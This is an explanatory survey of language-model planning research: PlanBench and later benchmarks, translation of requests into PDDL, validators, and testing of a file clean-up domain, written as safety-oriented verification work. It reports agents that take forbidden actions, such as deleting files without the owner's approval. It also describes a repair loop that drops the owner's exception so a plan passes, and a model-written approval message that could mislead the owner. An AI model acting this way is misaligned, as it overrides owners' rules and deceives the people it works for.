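In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks for language models in which software checks every plan. Many tasks come from Blocksworld, a standard domain about stacking blocks into towers. These tasks are small, with at most five blocks, and the shortest plan for each takes at most 16 steps. The language models of the time often wrote plans that looked plausible but failed validation. They did even worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a planner. This suggested that the models relied more on familiar words than on the rules.

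Later work by the same group found that asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompts were narrow and problem-specific. Having a model criticise its own plans made them worse, while feedback from a sound external checker improved them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through many steps before answering), did much better on PlanBench but remained unreliable on larger tasks. It recognised only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld tasks as unsolvable.

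### Newer models against planners

More recent tests on solvable tasks have given different results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with three conventional planners on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. Each conventional planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

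The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of all names. The version of the study that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, reports these results:

| Planner or language model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
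| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small and depends on the choice of domains. It beat all three planners in four domains and lost to at least one of them in the other four. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 tasks about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than any language model solved.

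With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, so it relied on familiar words much less than the early models did. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across them. In one domain, about delivering packages, it solved four more tasks with random names than with normal ones. Since the random names can hardly have helped, results from single attempts probably vary by a few tasks, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a lead of 11.

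The language models need far more computing power than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a model could find some valid plan, and they write that conventional planners remain clearly better at finding a shortest one.

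The totals also don't show what each system returns when it fails to find a valid plan. A sound planner returns nothing, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid, so users need a validator to tell which of its plans to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks.

### Ordinary language, single actions and impossible tasks

A study from October 2026 seems much less favourable. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, and the best agent that acted step by step solved 40%. But its design differs from that of the Corrêa study in almost every respect:

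| | Corrêa and colleagues | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Mainly reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, none of them reasoning models |
| Input | PDDL files | A description in ordinary language, with the PDDL hidden |
| Tasks | 360, some with plans of over 1,000 steps | 50, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 steps |
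| Way of working | A complete plan | A complete plan, or one action at a time |
| Impossible tasks | Not tested | 10 of the 50 |

The percentages therefore cannot show whether language models have become better or worse. The 2026 study deliberately used older models because it tested prompting methods and agent designs developed for such models. GPT-4.1, also not a reasoning model, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks.

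The study consisted of 1,800 runs. In 1,200 of them, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the other 600, an agent acted through tools that either showed the current state or changed it. If the agent tried an action whose precondition was false, the run ended immediately, because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in real use.

All four models did worse when they acted one step at a time than when they planned in advance. Acting one step at a time should never be harder under these rules, because an agent can look up the task, work out a whole plan and then carry it out within the call limit. The models checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Forbidden actions ended 84% of the failed runs on solvable tasks.

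In one agent design, a second call to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. This reduced the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action only from 67% to 66%, and many more runs used up their calls. The reviewer could see only what the agent had already seen and could not look up the state itself.

The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs (9%). When an agent acting step by step missed that a task was impossible, the run ended with a forbidden action about nine times in ten. In the clean-up, this would be an agent that cannot get approval and tries to delete the file anyway. Only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with the opposite mistake, a claim that no plan existed.

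Making a model larger may not make it better at recognising impossible tasks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change. They were hardly better at judging what could ever become true, which an agent must know to recognise a dead end. On questions about whether a fact was reachable, the accuracy of one 27-billion-parameter model rose from 57% to 70% when it received a complete list of the reachable states. Its accuracy fell to 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because it described the task wrongly in the program. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

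### Reaching the goal after a forbidden call

Many tests of agents record only whether the task was done at the end. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how long a run stays valid. A prefix of a run is its first k tool calls, and it is executable if every call in it was allowed when the agent made it. If the third of six calls is the first invalid one, the run's first-error depth is 3, and the first two calls, a third of the run, are valid.

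The comparison included three ways of working. An agent can decide on one tool call at a time, write a plan first and follow it unchecked, or write a plan that another language-model call checks and sends back for revision until it passes. The table gives the share of runs in which every tool call was valid and the share that completed the task, with 200 tasks in each row. BFCL and ToolSandbox are collections of tasks for agents that use tools.

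| Tasks and language model | Way of working | Every call valid | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | One call at a time | 69% | 61% |
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | Checked plan | 94% | 94% |
| BFCL, Llama 4 Maverick | One call at a time | 37% | 27% |
| BFCL, Llama 4 Maverick | Unchecked plan | 5% | 74% |
| BFCL, Llama 4 Maverick | Checked plan | 88% | 79% |
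| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | Unchecked plan | 48% | 69% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | Checked plan | 94% | 63% |

With an unchecked plan, Llama 4 Maverick completed 148 of the 200 BFCL tasks, but in 138 of those runs it made at least one invalid call. Judged only by results, the agent looks fairly capable. How much the invalid calls matter to an owner with approval rules depends on whether the system rejects them. In the tests, the software did, and the agent could try something else, but an ordinary operating system would delete a file even if the owner's rules required approval first.

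Checking the plan first did not always help. On 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, it changed the share of fully valid runs by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a user's replies can make a plan out of date before the agent has finished it, but they did not test this explanation.

### Whether language models still need an external checker

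In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help with planning inside a larger system they called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a sound external checker such as VAL tests it. If the plan fails, the model receives the checker's report and tries again. Howey and colleagues built the same cycle for human planners. The system accepts only plans that pass, so every accepted plan is valid even if the model is unreliable.

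Part of the case for this design was that language models rarely wrote valid plans for anything but small tasks. The Corrêa study found that this no longer holds for the newest models it tested, but the guarantee never depended on it. A better model needs fewer attempts, which makes the cycle faster and cheaper, but its plans still need checking as long as some of them are wrong. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to determine which plans were valid.

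The other part was that a language model cannot replace the checker, and the newer evidence on this is mixed. The reviewer in the October 2026 study was useless, but it used older models and had no access to the state. Language models also checked the plans in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiments, and on two of the three collections these checks considerably raised the share of fully valid runs. However, about 6% of the GPT-5.4 runs with a checked plan contained an invalid call. This may be acceptable where the tools reject such calls or mistakes are easy to undo. If even one wrong deletion is unacceptable, a sound checker is the better choice, and for a plan in PDDL it is also much cheaper than another call to a language model.

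A validator needs a complete PDDL specification, and anyone who has one could give it to a planner instead of asking a language model for a plan. For many tasks this is simpler. A language model is more useful on tasks that the available planners can't solve, such as many of the sandwich tasks, or when the owner has wishes about the plan that nobody has written in PDDL. The validator then ensures that the plan follows the written rules, while the rest depends on the model's judgement and is not guaranteed.

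The cycle also has no built-in stopping point if the task is unsolvable. The validator keeps rejecting plans, but these rejections don't show that no valid plan exists, and the models in the October 2026 study seldom noticed when a task was unsolvable. A developer therefore has to limit the number of attempts. Once the limit is reached, the system can run a complete planner, which may find a plan or prove that none exists. If the planner does neither, the system can ask the owner.

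## Having a language model write the specification

Planners and validators need a finished specification, but most people who use an agent cannot write PDDL. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used language models to translate ordinary language into PDDL. A planner can still guarantee a valid plan, but only for the task as the language model specified it.

### From a description to a plan

In 2023, Bo Liu, Peter Stone and colleagues published LLM+P, an early system of this kind. An expert wrote the domain file in advance, and the prompt included a sample description with its PDDL translation. The language model wrote the problem file, a conventional planner solved it, and the language model translated the plan into ordinary language. Later systems needed less prepared material and began to send error messages back to the language model, according to *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and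 colleagues, 2026).

The usual procedure now looks like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, often with the domain file and an example, and writes PDDL.
2. A parser checks the syntax. It or a separate program also checks that the file uses only declared objects and predicates.
3. A planner looks for a plan.
4. A validator checks the plan.
5. If any step fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt, and the language model revises its PDDL. This repeats until every check passes or the attempts run out.

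### Four tests of a translation

Suppose the disk holds `f1`, `f2` and `tax`, and the owner asks the agent to "free the disk but keep the tax file". The language model receives the clean-up domain and writes this problem file:

```
(define (problem free-disk)
  (:domain file-cleanup)
  (:objects f1 f2 tax - file)
  (:init (on-disk f1) (on-disk f2) (on-disk tax))
  (:goal (and (not (on-disk f1)) (not (on-disk f2))
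    (not (on-disk tax))))
)
```

The PDDL file parses, the planner returns a nine-step plan, and the validator accepts it. The plan backs up the tax file, requests approval and deletes the tax file. Every automatic check has passed, though the owner may still notice the mistake when the approval request arrives.

A correct translation has `(on-disk tax)` as its last condition. No action in this domain puts a file back on the disk, so a file that is there at the end never left. Researchers who have a correct version, called the reference, can apply four tests, each stricter than the one before:

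- **It parses.** The file follows PDDL's grammar and uses only names that the domain declares.
- **It is solvable.** A planner finds a plan for it.
- **Its plans work in the reference.** A validator accepts them when it checks them against the reference files.
- **It is equivalent to the reference.** Both describe the same task, even if they use different object names.

Five possible goals for the owner's request show how far each test gets:

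| Conditions in the goal | Parses | Solvable | Plan works in the reference | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f1` and `f2` off the disk, `(keep tax)` | No | | | |
| All three files off the disk, `tax` on the disk | Yes | No | | |
| All three files off the disk | Yes | Yes | No | |
| `f1` and `f2` off the disk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a shortest plan | No |
| `f1` and `f2` off the disk, `tax` on the disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

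The goal in the fourth row does not mention the tax file. A shortest plan has six steps and leaves that file alone, so it works in the reference. But a plan that deletes all three files is also valid for this goal, and a language model writing its own plan might choose it. Testing more plans may not reveal the problem. There are 80 plans with six steps and hundreds with seven, but deleting the tax file as well takes at least nine steps, so none of the hundred shortest plans deletes it.

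An owner who already had a reference would not need a translation, so only the first two tests are available in ordinary use. The version that deletes the tax file passes both.

### Translating only the goal

A language model has the least to write when the domain and initial state already exist and only the goal is missing. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) studied this case for video game testing in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. An expert writes one domain per game, which can be reused for hundreds of tests, and software reads the initial state from the game. The testers only have to say what should happen, and the language model translates that into a PDDL goal.

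Employees of the researchers' company wrote 90 goals for eight domains. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domains. The domains could express only 45 of the goals. For the rest, the correct answer was "Goal cannot be expressed" with a short reason. Six language models from 2025 each tried every goal once and scored between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The best and worst models differed by only three or four goals, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

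Each language model also wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 requests that the domain could not express. This mistake is more dangerous for an agent. For example, the clean-up domain has no predicate for "the files I no longer need", so if an owner asks the agent to delete them, any goal the language model writes is a guess. Such mistakes were much more common before Balyo and colleagues listed in the prompt the reasons a goal might be inexpressible. They also found that accuracy fell when the prompt contained a long initial state, so they supplied only the list of objects.

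### Translating a whole problem

When the language model writes a whole problem file, it also has to specify the objects and the initial facts. The best-known benchmark for this is Planetarium, which Max Zuo and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 145,000 descriptions with reference files, from three domains: stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls, and robots painting floor tiles.

Planetarium tests for equivalence, the strictest of the four tests. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that Planetarium first completes partly specified goals, then represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts and compares the graphs. Completing the goals matters because goals written differently can mean the same thing. In the clean-up, every deleted file has a backup, so adding `(backed-up f1)` to a goal that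 already requires deleting `f1` doesn't change what the goal means. Recognising this takes knowledge of the domain, so someone has to write code for each new domain.

A 2026 survey still quotes Planetarium scores of 24.8% to 34.2%. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 24.8%. About 96% of its files parsed and 94% were solvable, so most were solvable but described the wrong task.

Newer language models do far better. Rosa and colleagues ran three of them on 60 Planetarium problems, with up to three attempts at each problem. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a plan that VAL confirmed, and matched the description according to a further language-model call, the critic. They tested for equivalence afterwards, so the result could not influence the repairs. The percentages exclude a few runs that timed out.

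| Language model | Example in the prompt | Solvable | Accepted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 83% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, acceptance is a poor guide to correctness. The two newer language models produce nearly as many correct files as accepted ones, at least on small tasks from well-known domains with fairly formal descriptions. Still, four of the 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed without an example passed every check but described a different task from the one intended.

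The results look worse for tasks with quantities or durations. Given an example, 97% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Opus 4.7's passed the checks, but only 13% and 22% matched the reference. The equivalence test does not cover these domains, so Rosa and colleagues compared the files fact by fact, allowing only for different object names. This comparison can reject correct files. On Planetarium without an example, only 77% of Opus 4.7's files matched, although all were equivalent to the reference. The true error rate for quantities and durations is therefore unknown, but some errors are real. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini left out an explicit request to minimise how often a rover recharges, and the file still passed the checks.

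The critic had missed that omission. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts on GPT-4.1 mini's files by hand. They found that 3 of the 12 files it had accepted did not match the description, and that 8 of the 12 it had rejected did match. The critic had rejected one of those 8 on the grounds that a crate could not be clear while it stood on another crate, but "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

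Training on matching pairs of text and PDDL can help small language models write PDDL. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* introduced NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 such pairs from 13 domains, and tested on 1,000 tasks kept out of the training data. Of the files from Llama 3.1 8B that parsed, a planner could solve 10% before the model was trained and 80% afterwards. Up to five rounds of planner feedback added less than one percentage point. The same training lowered the result for another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 38% to 30%. All the text descriptions came from templates, so the gains may not carry over to requests that people write.

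In the same experiments, the reported agreement between the resulting plans and those for the reference files was 81% for the trained Llama with feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the test tasks were all meant to be solvable, but only about 69% of all the model's files both parsed and had a plan.

### What repair can break

A planner's error message concerns the PDDL file, not the owner's request. For example, the second goal in the table above requires the tax file to be both off the disk and on it, so the planner reports that no plan exists. Removing either condition fixes the error, but the error message doesn't show which one the owner meant. If the language model removes `(on-disk tax)`, the next round produces a plan that deletes the tax file, and the loop ends successfully.

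In a more ordinary case from the NL-PDDL-Bench experiments, a file about parcel deliveries does not state that two places are connected, so no truck can move between them. In response to the planner's report, the language model adds the connection. This is right if the description mentions the road, but otherwise the plan depends on a road that may not exist.

Repair had mixed results in Rosa and colleagues' tests. On Planetarium without an example, it raised the number of GPT-4.1 mini's accepted files from 20 to 30 out of 60, but the number of equivalent ones only from 11 to 16. On 60 tasks from three other domains, repair reduced the number of files that matched the reference from 40 to 34, though some of the files that no longer matched may still have been correct.

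These loops also cannot succeed on a task that is really impossible. Rosa and colleagues prompt the model for a problem that a planner can solve, and NL-PDDL-Bench includes only solvable tasks. But an owner may well ask for something the rules forbid, and then "no plan exists" is the right answer. It is safer to let the loop correct syntax and undeclared names by itself, but to ask the owner before it changes a goal or an initial fact to make a task solvable.

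### Translating a domain

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPAR* that domains are harder to write than problem files because the language model has to work out general rules that fit together. A missing precondition in a domain affects every task that uses it, whereas an error in a problem file affects only one.

In SPAR, a language model writes domains for drones one action at a time and corrects the errors that a syntax checker finds. Across 30 domains with nine problems each, a planner found plans for up to 95% of the problems. This result covers only the first two tests, and people had corrected any syntax errors that remained after the model's last attempt. Plans from the reference domain worked in the generated domains more often than the reverse. This suggests that the generated domains tended to allow too much, which is the worse error for an owner who relies on preconditions.

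Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, combine the two directions in one score:

score = ½ × (share of reference plans valid in the generated domain + share of generated plans valid in the reference domain)

Suppose a language model writes the clean-up domain but omits the rule that `delete` requires an approval. For two files, all 80 shortest reference plans remain valid, so the first share is 1. The generated domain's shortest plans have four steps and skip the approvals, so none of them is valid in the reference and the second share is 0. The score is 50%. If the model instead adds an unnecessary rule that approval requests must come after the backup, only 20 of the 80 reference plans remain valid, but every plan from the generated domain works in the reference, so the score is 62.5%. Reporting the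 two shares separately is more informative, because the scores are fairly close even though only the first domain lets the agent delete files without approval.

Oswald and colleagues used two kinds of feedback to improve generated domains. The first comes from running known good plans in the generated domain and recording where they fail. This can detect a needless rule but not a missing one, because good plans still work when a rule is missing. The second comes from making new plans in the generated domain and checking that they contain actions that every correct plan needs. For example, this check would show that a plan for deleting `f1` lacks `(request-approval f1)`. Both kinds need sample problems that someone has already solved in a correct domain.

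A search program then tried different feedback messages and continued from the most promising version of the domain. Over eight domains with 20 runs each, GPT-5 mini averaged 54% without feedback and up to 72% with it. Choosing messages at random worked almost as well as searching (71%). None of the three language models tested got a perfect score in more than 46 of 160 runs with any type of feedback.

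PDDLCoder writes both the domain and the problem. Its language model works much like a programmer, choosing when to edit a file, run the parser or call the planner. It receives a short description and the names of the actions, and has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects itself. A second language-model call reviews each plan without seeing the PDDL, so that it judges whether the plan makes sense for the description. Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains and ran each resulting plan in a simulation of the correct domain:

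| Method, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Plans that worked, of 106 |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 (90%) |
| PDDLCoder without the plan review | 73 (69%) |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translation method | 48 (45%) |
| The language model plans directly, step by step | 79 (75%) |

The review helped most in a domain where a robot arm moves rings between pegs. The description does not say outright that the arm cannot take a ring from under another, and the generated domains often allowed it. In that domain, 93% of the plans worked with the review and 40% without it. Results also depend heavily on the language model. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved none of the problems, mostly because the files did not parse. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once.

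A generated domain can produce a working plan and still be incorrect. The simulation tests only one plan per problem, and the domain could allow many harmful plans that the planner did not return. This matters little to someone who needs only that plan, but a monitor that uses the domain to decide which tool calls to allow depends on every precondition being correct.

How much translating into PDDL helps also depends on the language model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let a language model write and repair both files without human help. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% of the tasks in each set when it planned directly and 90% to 100% when it used PDDL and a planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. On tasks about scheduling meetings and trips, PDDL made little difference for either model.

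### Why the scores cannot be ranked

These studies measure different things, so comparing the 96% for game testers' goals with PDDLCoder's 90% does not show which method is better.

| Study | The language model writes | It receives | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balyo and colleagues | The goal | Domain, objects, informal request | A correct goal, or recognising that none is possible |
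| Rosa and colleagues | The problem | Domain, fairly formal description | Several measures, from solvable to equivalent |
| *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* | The problem | Description made from a template | Several measures, mainly whether a planner finds a plan |
| Huang and colleagues, SPAR | The domain and problems | Types, description of each action | A planner finds a plan |
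| Oswald and colleagues | The domain | Description of each action, feedback from solved problems | Plans work in both directions |
| Laule and colleagues | Domain and problem | Short description, action names | One plan works in a simulation |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Domain and problem | Description of the task | Another language model judges the plan correct |

The tasks also differ, as do the language models, which range from GPT-4.1 mini to Opus 4.7. The NL-PDDL-Bench results give the share of solvable files only among those that parse, so a language model could raise its share by failing to produce valid PDDL for hard tasks. Using a language model as the judge also adds noise. When La Malfa and colleagues had the same GPT-5.4 results judged three times, the success rate for one set of tasks varied by 12 percentage points.

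Comparisons within one study are more reliable. They show, for instance, that a solvable file can be wrong, and that reviewing plans helped PDDLCoder.

### Who should write which part

An agent that always does the same kind of work needs one domain and many problems. A person can be responsible for the domain, a program can list the objects and initial facts, and the language model can translate only the goal. The model then writes just a few lines, which a person can compare with the original request. Balyo and colleagues recommend much the same division of work for games.

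If a language model drafts the domain, a person still has to read every precondition and effect of the actions that delete, send or pay for something. Testing a few sample tasks is not enough, because a missing precondition does not make any task fail. Where tools already have machine-readable definitions, a program can derive part of each action from those definitions without a language model.

The most important parts of the goal to check are its exceptions and conditions. The reader should be able to point to the PDDL that expresses each "but", "unless" or "only" in the request. Someone who cannot read PDDL can have a language model translate the goal back into ordinary language, preferably in a separate call that does not include the request. If that call includes the request, the model may repeat an exception from it that the PDDL lacks. After a repair, the reader also needs to see what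 changed since the first draft. These checks do not reveal a rule that the owner forgot to mention, because even a faithful translation of the request into PDDL would omit it.

The protection of a file that the agent must never delete should not depend on translating each request correctly. The domain's author can add `(deletable ?f)` to the precondition of `delete`, and the program that writes the initial state can list this fact for `f1` and `f2` but not for `tax`. The faulty goal from the example then has no plan, and the owner learns of the mistake before the agent deletes anything. This protection works only if the repair loop cannot edit the initial state.

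## Testing a specification before relying on it

A specification can match the owner's request exactly and still describe the disk incorrectly. Planners and validators cannot find such errors by themselves, but tests can find some of them if the author knows what to look for.

### Where the clean-up files and the disk differ

The action `back-up` requires only that the file is on the disk. On a real machine, copying also fails if the backup drive is full or unplugged, or if another program has locked the file. An author can add a condition for each of these but can never list everything that might stop an ordinary action. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. It does little harm as long as the tool reports the failure, because the agent then knows that there is no copy. Leaving out one of the owner's rules is worse. If `delete` lacks the condition `(approved ?f)`, the agent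 can delete a file without approval, and no error message will reveal the omission.

An action can also have effects that its description omits. Suppose the owner's machine synchronises the backup folder with the disk, so that deleting a file also deletes its copy a minute later. The domain lists only the loss of `on-disk`, so according to the specification a safe copy remains after each deletion, but the owner loses every deleted file. The difficulty of listing all such indirect effects is called the ramification problem. Derived predicates help with the effects an author knows about. For example, the domain could define `backed-up` as having a copy on a drive that the machine does not synchronise, so copies in the synchronised folder would no longer count.

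Some facts are hard or impossible to observe. `(backed-up f1)` should mean that the owner could get the file back, but a program that looks at the backup drive can confirm only that it holds a file with the right name and size, which may be damaged. Reading the copy and comparing it with the original is a better test. The author can add an action for this comparison and make `delete` require its result. No similar test can show whether the owner still needs a file, so the domain has to leave that to the approval request.

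In the domain, `request-approval` always produces approval, but owners sometimes refuse or don't answer. Software that updates its state from the domain alone would record an approval as soon as the agent asked. In a safer version, the action adds only `(asked ?f)`, and the program that receives the owner's answer adds `(approved ?f)` if the owner agrees. A classical planner then can't find a plan for deleting the file until the owner has approved, so the agent has to plan the request first and the deletion later.

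Other people and programs change the disk too. If the owner edits `f1` after the backup, `(backed-up f1)` stays true in the specification, and the agent may delete the only copy of the edits. To prevent this, a program can compare the file with its copy again just before the deletion and remove the fact if they differ. The file can still change between the comparison and the deletion unless the program locks it. The owner's approval can go out of date in the same way, because it applied to the file as it was at the time.

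Finally, the harm may lie in the content of an argument. The owner receives the approval request as a message, which a language model may write. `(request-approval f1)` is the same ground action whether the message describes the file as an old cache or as the only draft of a thesis, and a misled owner may approve the wrong deletion. A predicate for misleading text would help only if a program could decide when it is true. A developer can instead replace the free text with a fixed form that a program fills in with the file's path, size and date.

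### Asking the planner for the forbidden outcome

Some errors show up without any contact with a real disk. The author describes a state that must never occur and gives it to the planner as the goal. The domain passes the test if no plan exists. For the clean-up, the forbidden outcome is a file that is neither on the disk nor backed up:

```
(:goal (exists (?f - file)
  (and (not (on-disk ?f)) (not (backed-up ?f)))))
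```

With the original domain and two files, the planner searches all 25 reachable states and reports that no plan exists. With `purge-backup` added, it returns the four-step plan that ends by purging the last copy. Only a complete planner's report that no plan exists counts as a pass.

Each rule needs its own test, with the outcome the rule forbids as the planner's goal. For example, the goal "off the disk and not approved" tests whether the agent can delete a file without permission. The result holds only for the objects and initial facts in that PDDL problem file, so the author should repeat the test with different ones.

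Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, warn that testing a domain by asking only for a forbidden outcome raises false alarms. Their example is a diver who photographs an underwater cave and uses one oxygen tank for each swim or photograph. The diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. They tested the domain with a planner and with a model checker, a program that searches a system's states for one that breaks a rule. When they asked only for the forbidden outcome, both programs found a plan that sends the diver into the cave with a single tank. No planner would choose this plan if its goal were to have the photograph and the diver back at the surface. When Shrinah and Eder added that goal and made the model checker stop on reaching it, neither program found a plan in which the diver drowns.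 Without the stop, the model checker found a plan in which the diver delivers the photograph, surfaces, dives again and drowns.

Shrinah and Eder worry that domain authors will respond to false alarms by adding needless preconditions that block useful plans. They are right to ignore the second dive if a planner chooses every step, but a language-model agent may keep acting after it finishes its task. Their definition of a genuine counterexample excludes plans with steps that the goal does not need, so it would also exclude the plan that purges the last backup. When a domain has to limit a language-model agent, leaving the goal open and accepting some false alarms is safer.

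Either way, the test misses the problem with the synchronised folder. Every deletion causes the forbidden outcome, but the domain does not list that side effect, so the planner still finds no plan that leads to it.

### Deleting one precondition at a time

An author also needs to know whether the tests themselves are good enough. Software engineers check this by mutation testing, in which they put a small error into a program and see whether any test fails. For a PDDL domain, a useful error to try is a missing precondition. The three actions in the clean-up have five conditions between them, so the author makes five faulty copies of the domain, each with one condition removed. The table shows how the copies do on four tests with two files:

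| Condition removed | A plan exists | Shortest plan has 6 steps | No plan loses a file | No plan deletes without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `on-disk` from `back-up` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `on-disk` from `request-approval` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `on-disk` from `delete` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `backed-up` from `delete` | Pass | **Fail** (4 steps) | **Fail** | Pass |
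| `approved` from `delete` | Pass | **Fail** (4 steps) | Pass | **Fail** |

Every copy passes the first test, because a missing precondition never invalidates a plan that worked before.

Three of the copies pass all four tests, so the author needs more tests. If `back-up` does not require the file to be on the disk, the agent can back up a file that no longer exists. The tests miss this because both files start on the disk and cannot leave it without a backup. The author can add a file `f3` that is not on the disk at the start and has no backup. The goal `(backed-up f3)` should then have no plan, but the faulty copy has a one-step plan. The goal `(approved f3)` reveals the missing condition in `request-approval` in the same way.

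No goal can reveal that `delete` is missing its `on-disk` precondition. Deleting a file that is already gone leaves the state unchanged, so the faulty copy reaches exactly the same states as the original. The author can find the error by giving a validator a plan that deletes `f1` twice. The validator rejects the second deletion under the original domain but accepts it under the faulty one.

This method shows only whether the tests protect the conditions that somebody has written.

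### Comparing predictions with a log

To find errors about the machine itself, the author needs evidence from the machine. The agent can work on a test disk while a separate program records the facts it observes before and after each tool call. The author then replays the log:

1. Translate the call into a ground action.
2. Test the precondition in the state observed before the call.
3. Calculate the next state from the action's effects.
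4. Compare it with the state observed after the call.
5. Continue from the observed state, so that one difference does not cause false differences later.

| What the log shows | Likely causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed call fails | Missing precondition, or an outcome that varies | The backup drive was full |
| A forbidden call succeeds | Precondition too strict, or an owner's rule that the tool does not enforce | The agent deleted a file without approval |
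| A predicted fact is missing | Wrong effect, or an outcome that varies | The owner refused |
| Another fact has changed | Unlisted side effect, or a change by someone else | The copy disappeared with the original |

Repeating the deletion helps to show why the copy disappeared. If a copy disappears after each of forty deletions, the deletions are probably responsible. If one disappears after only one of them, somebody may have removed it. The comparison cannot reveal a misleading approval message, because the log records only facts for which the domain has predicates.

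*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into an agent for simulated household tasks. A language model that also accepts images describes the scene in PDDL and writes a plan, and a validator checks the plan. Some plans that pass still fail when the agent carries them out, for example because it cannot pick up an object. The system then uses the failure to correct its PDDL description and tries again.

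The experiments compared SCOPE with an earlier system that uses a classical planner. In simple scenes, the earlier system completed 90% of tasks when only the agent changed anything, 78% when the scene also changed by itself, and 56% when later tasks depended on new properties of objects. SCOPE completed 88%, 85% and 88%. The two systems differ in several ways, so the figures do not isolate the benefit of correcting the description. An agent can also learn from a failed attempt to pick something up without doing much harm. The clean-up needs a test disk because an agent could delete the original before discovering that the backup is worthless.

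Programs can also learn whole action descriptions from logs. One cautious method treats every fact that was true before a successful call as a precondition, then drops any that was false before another successful call. It takes the effects from the changes between the states before and after each call. Suppose a log contains fifty deletions, and every deleted file was on the disk, backed up, approved and temporary. The method would make all four facts preconditions, so the resulting domain would never let the agent delete a permanent file. If the log also contained one deletion of a file with neither a backup nor an approval, which the operating system doesn't require, the method would drop both preconditions. The owner still has to supply the rules about what is permitted, because the log only records which calls succeeded.

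### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

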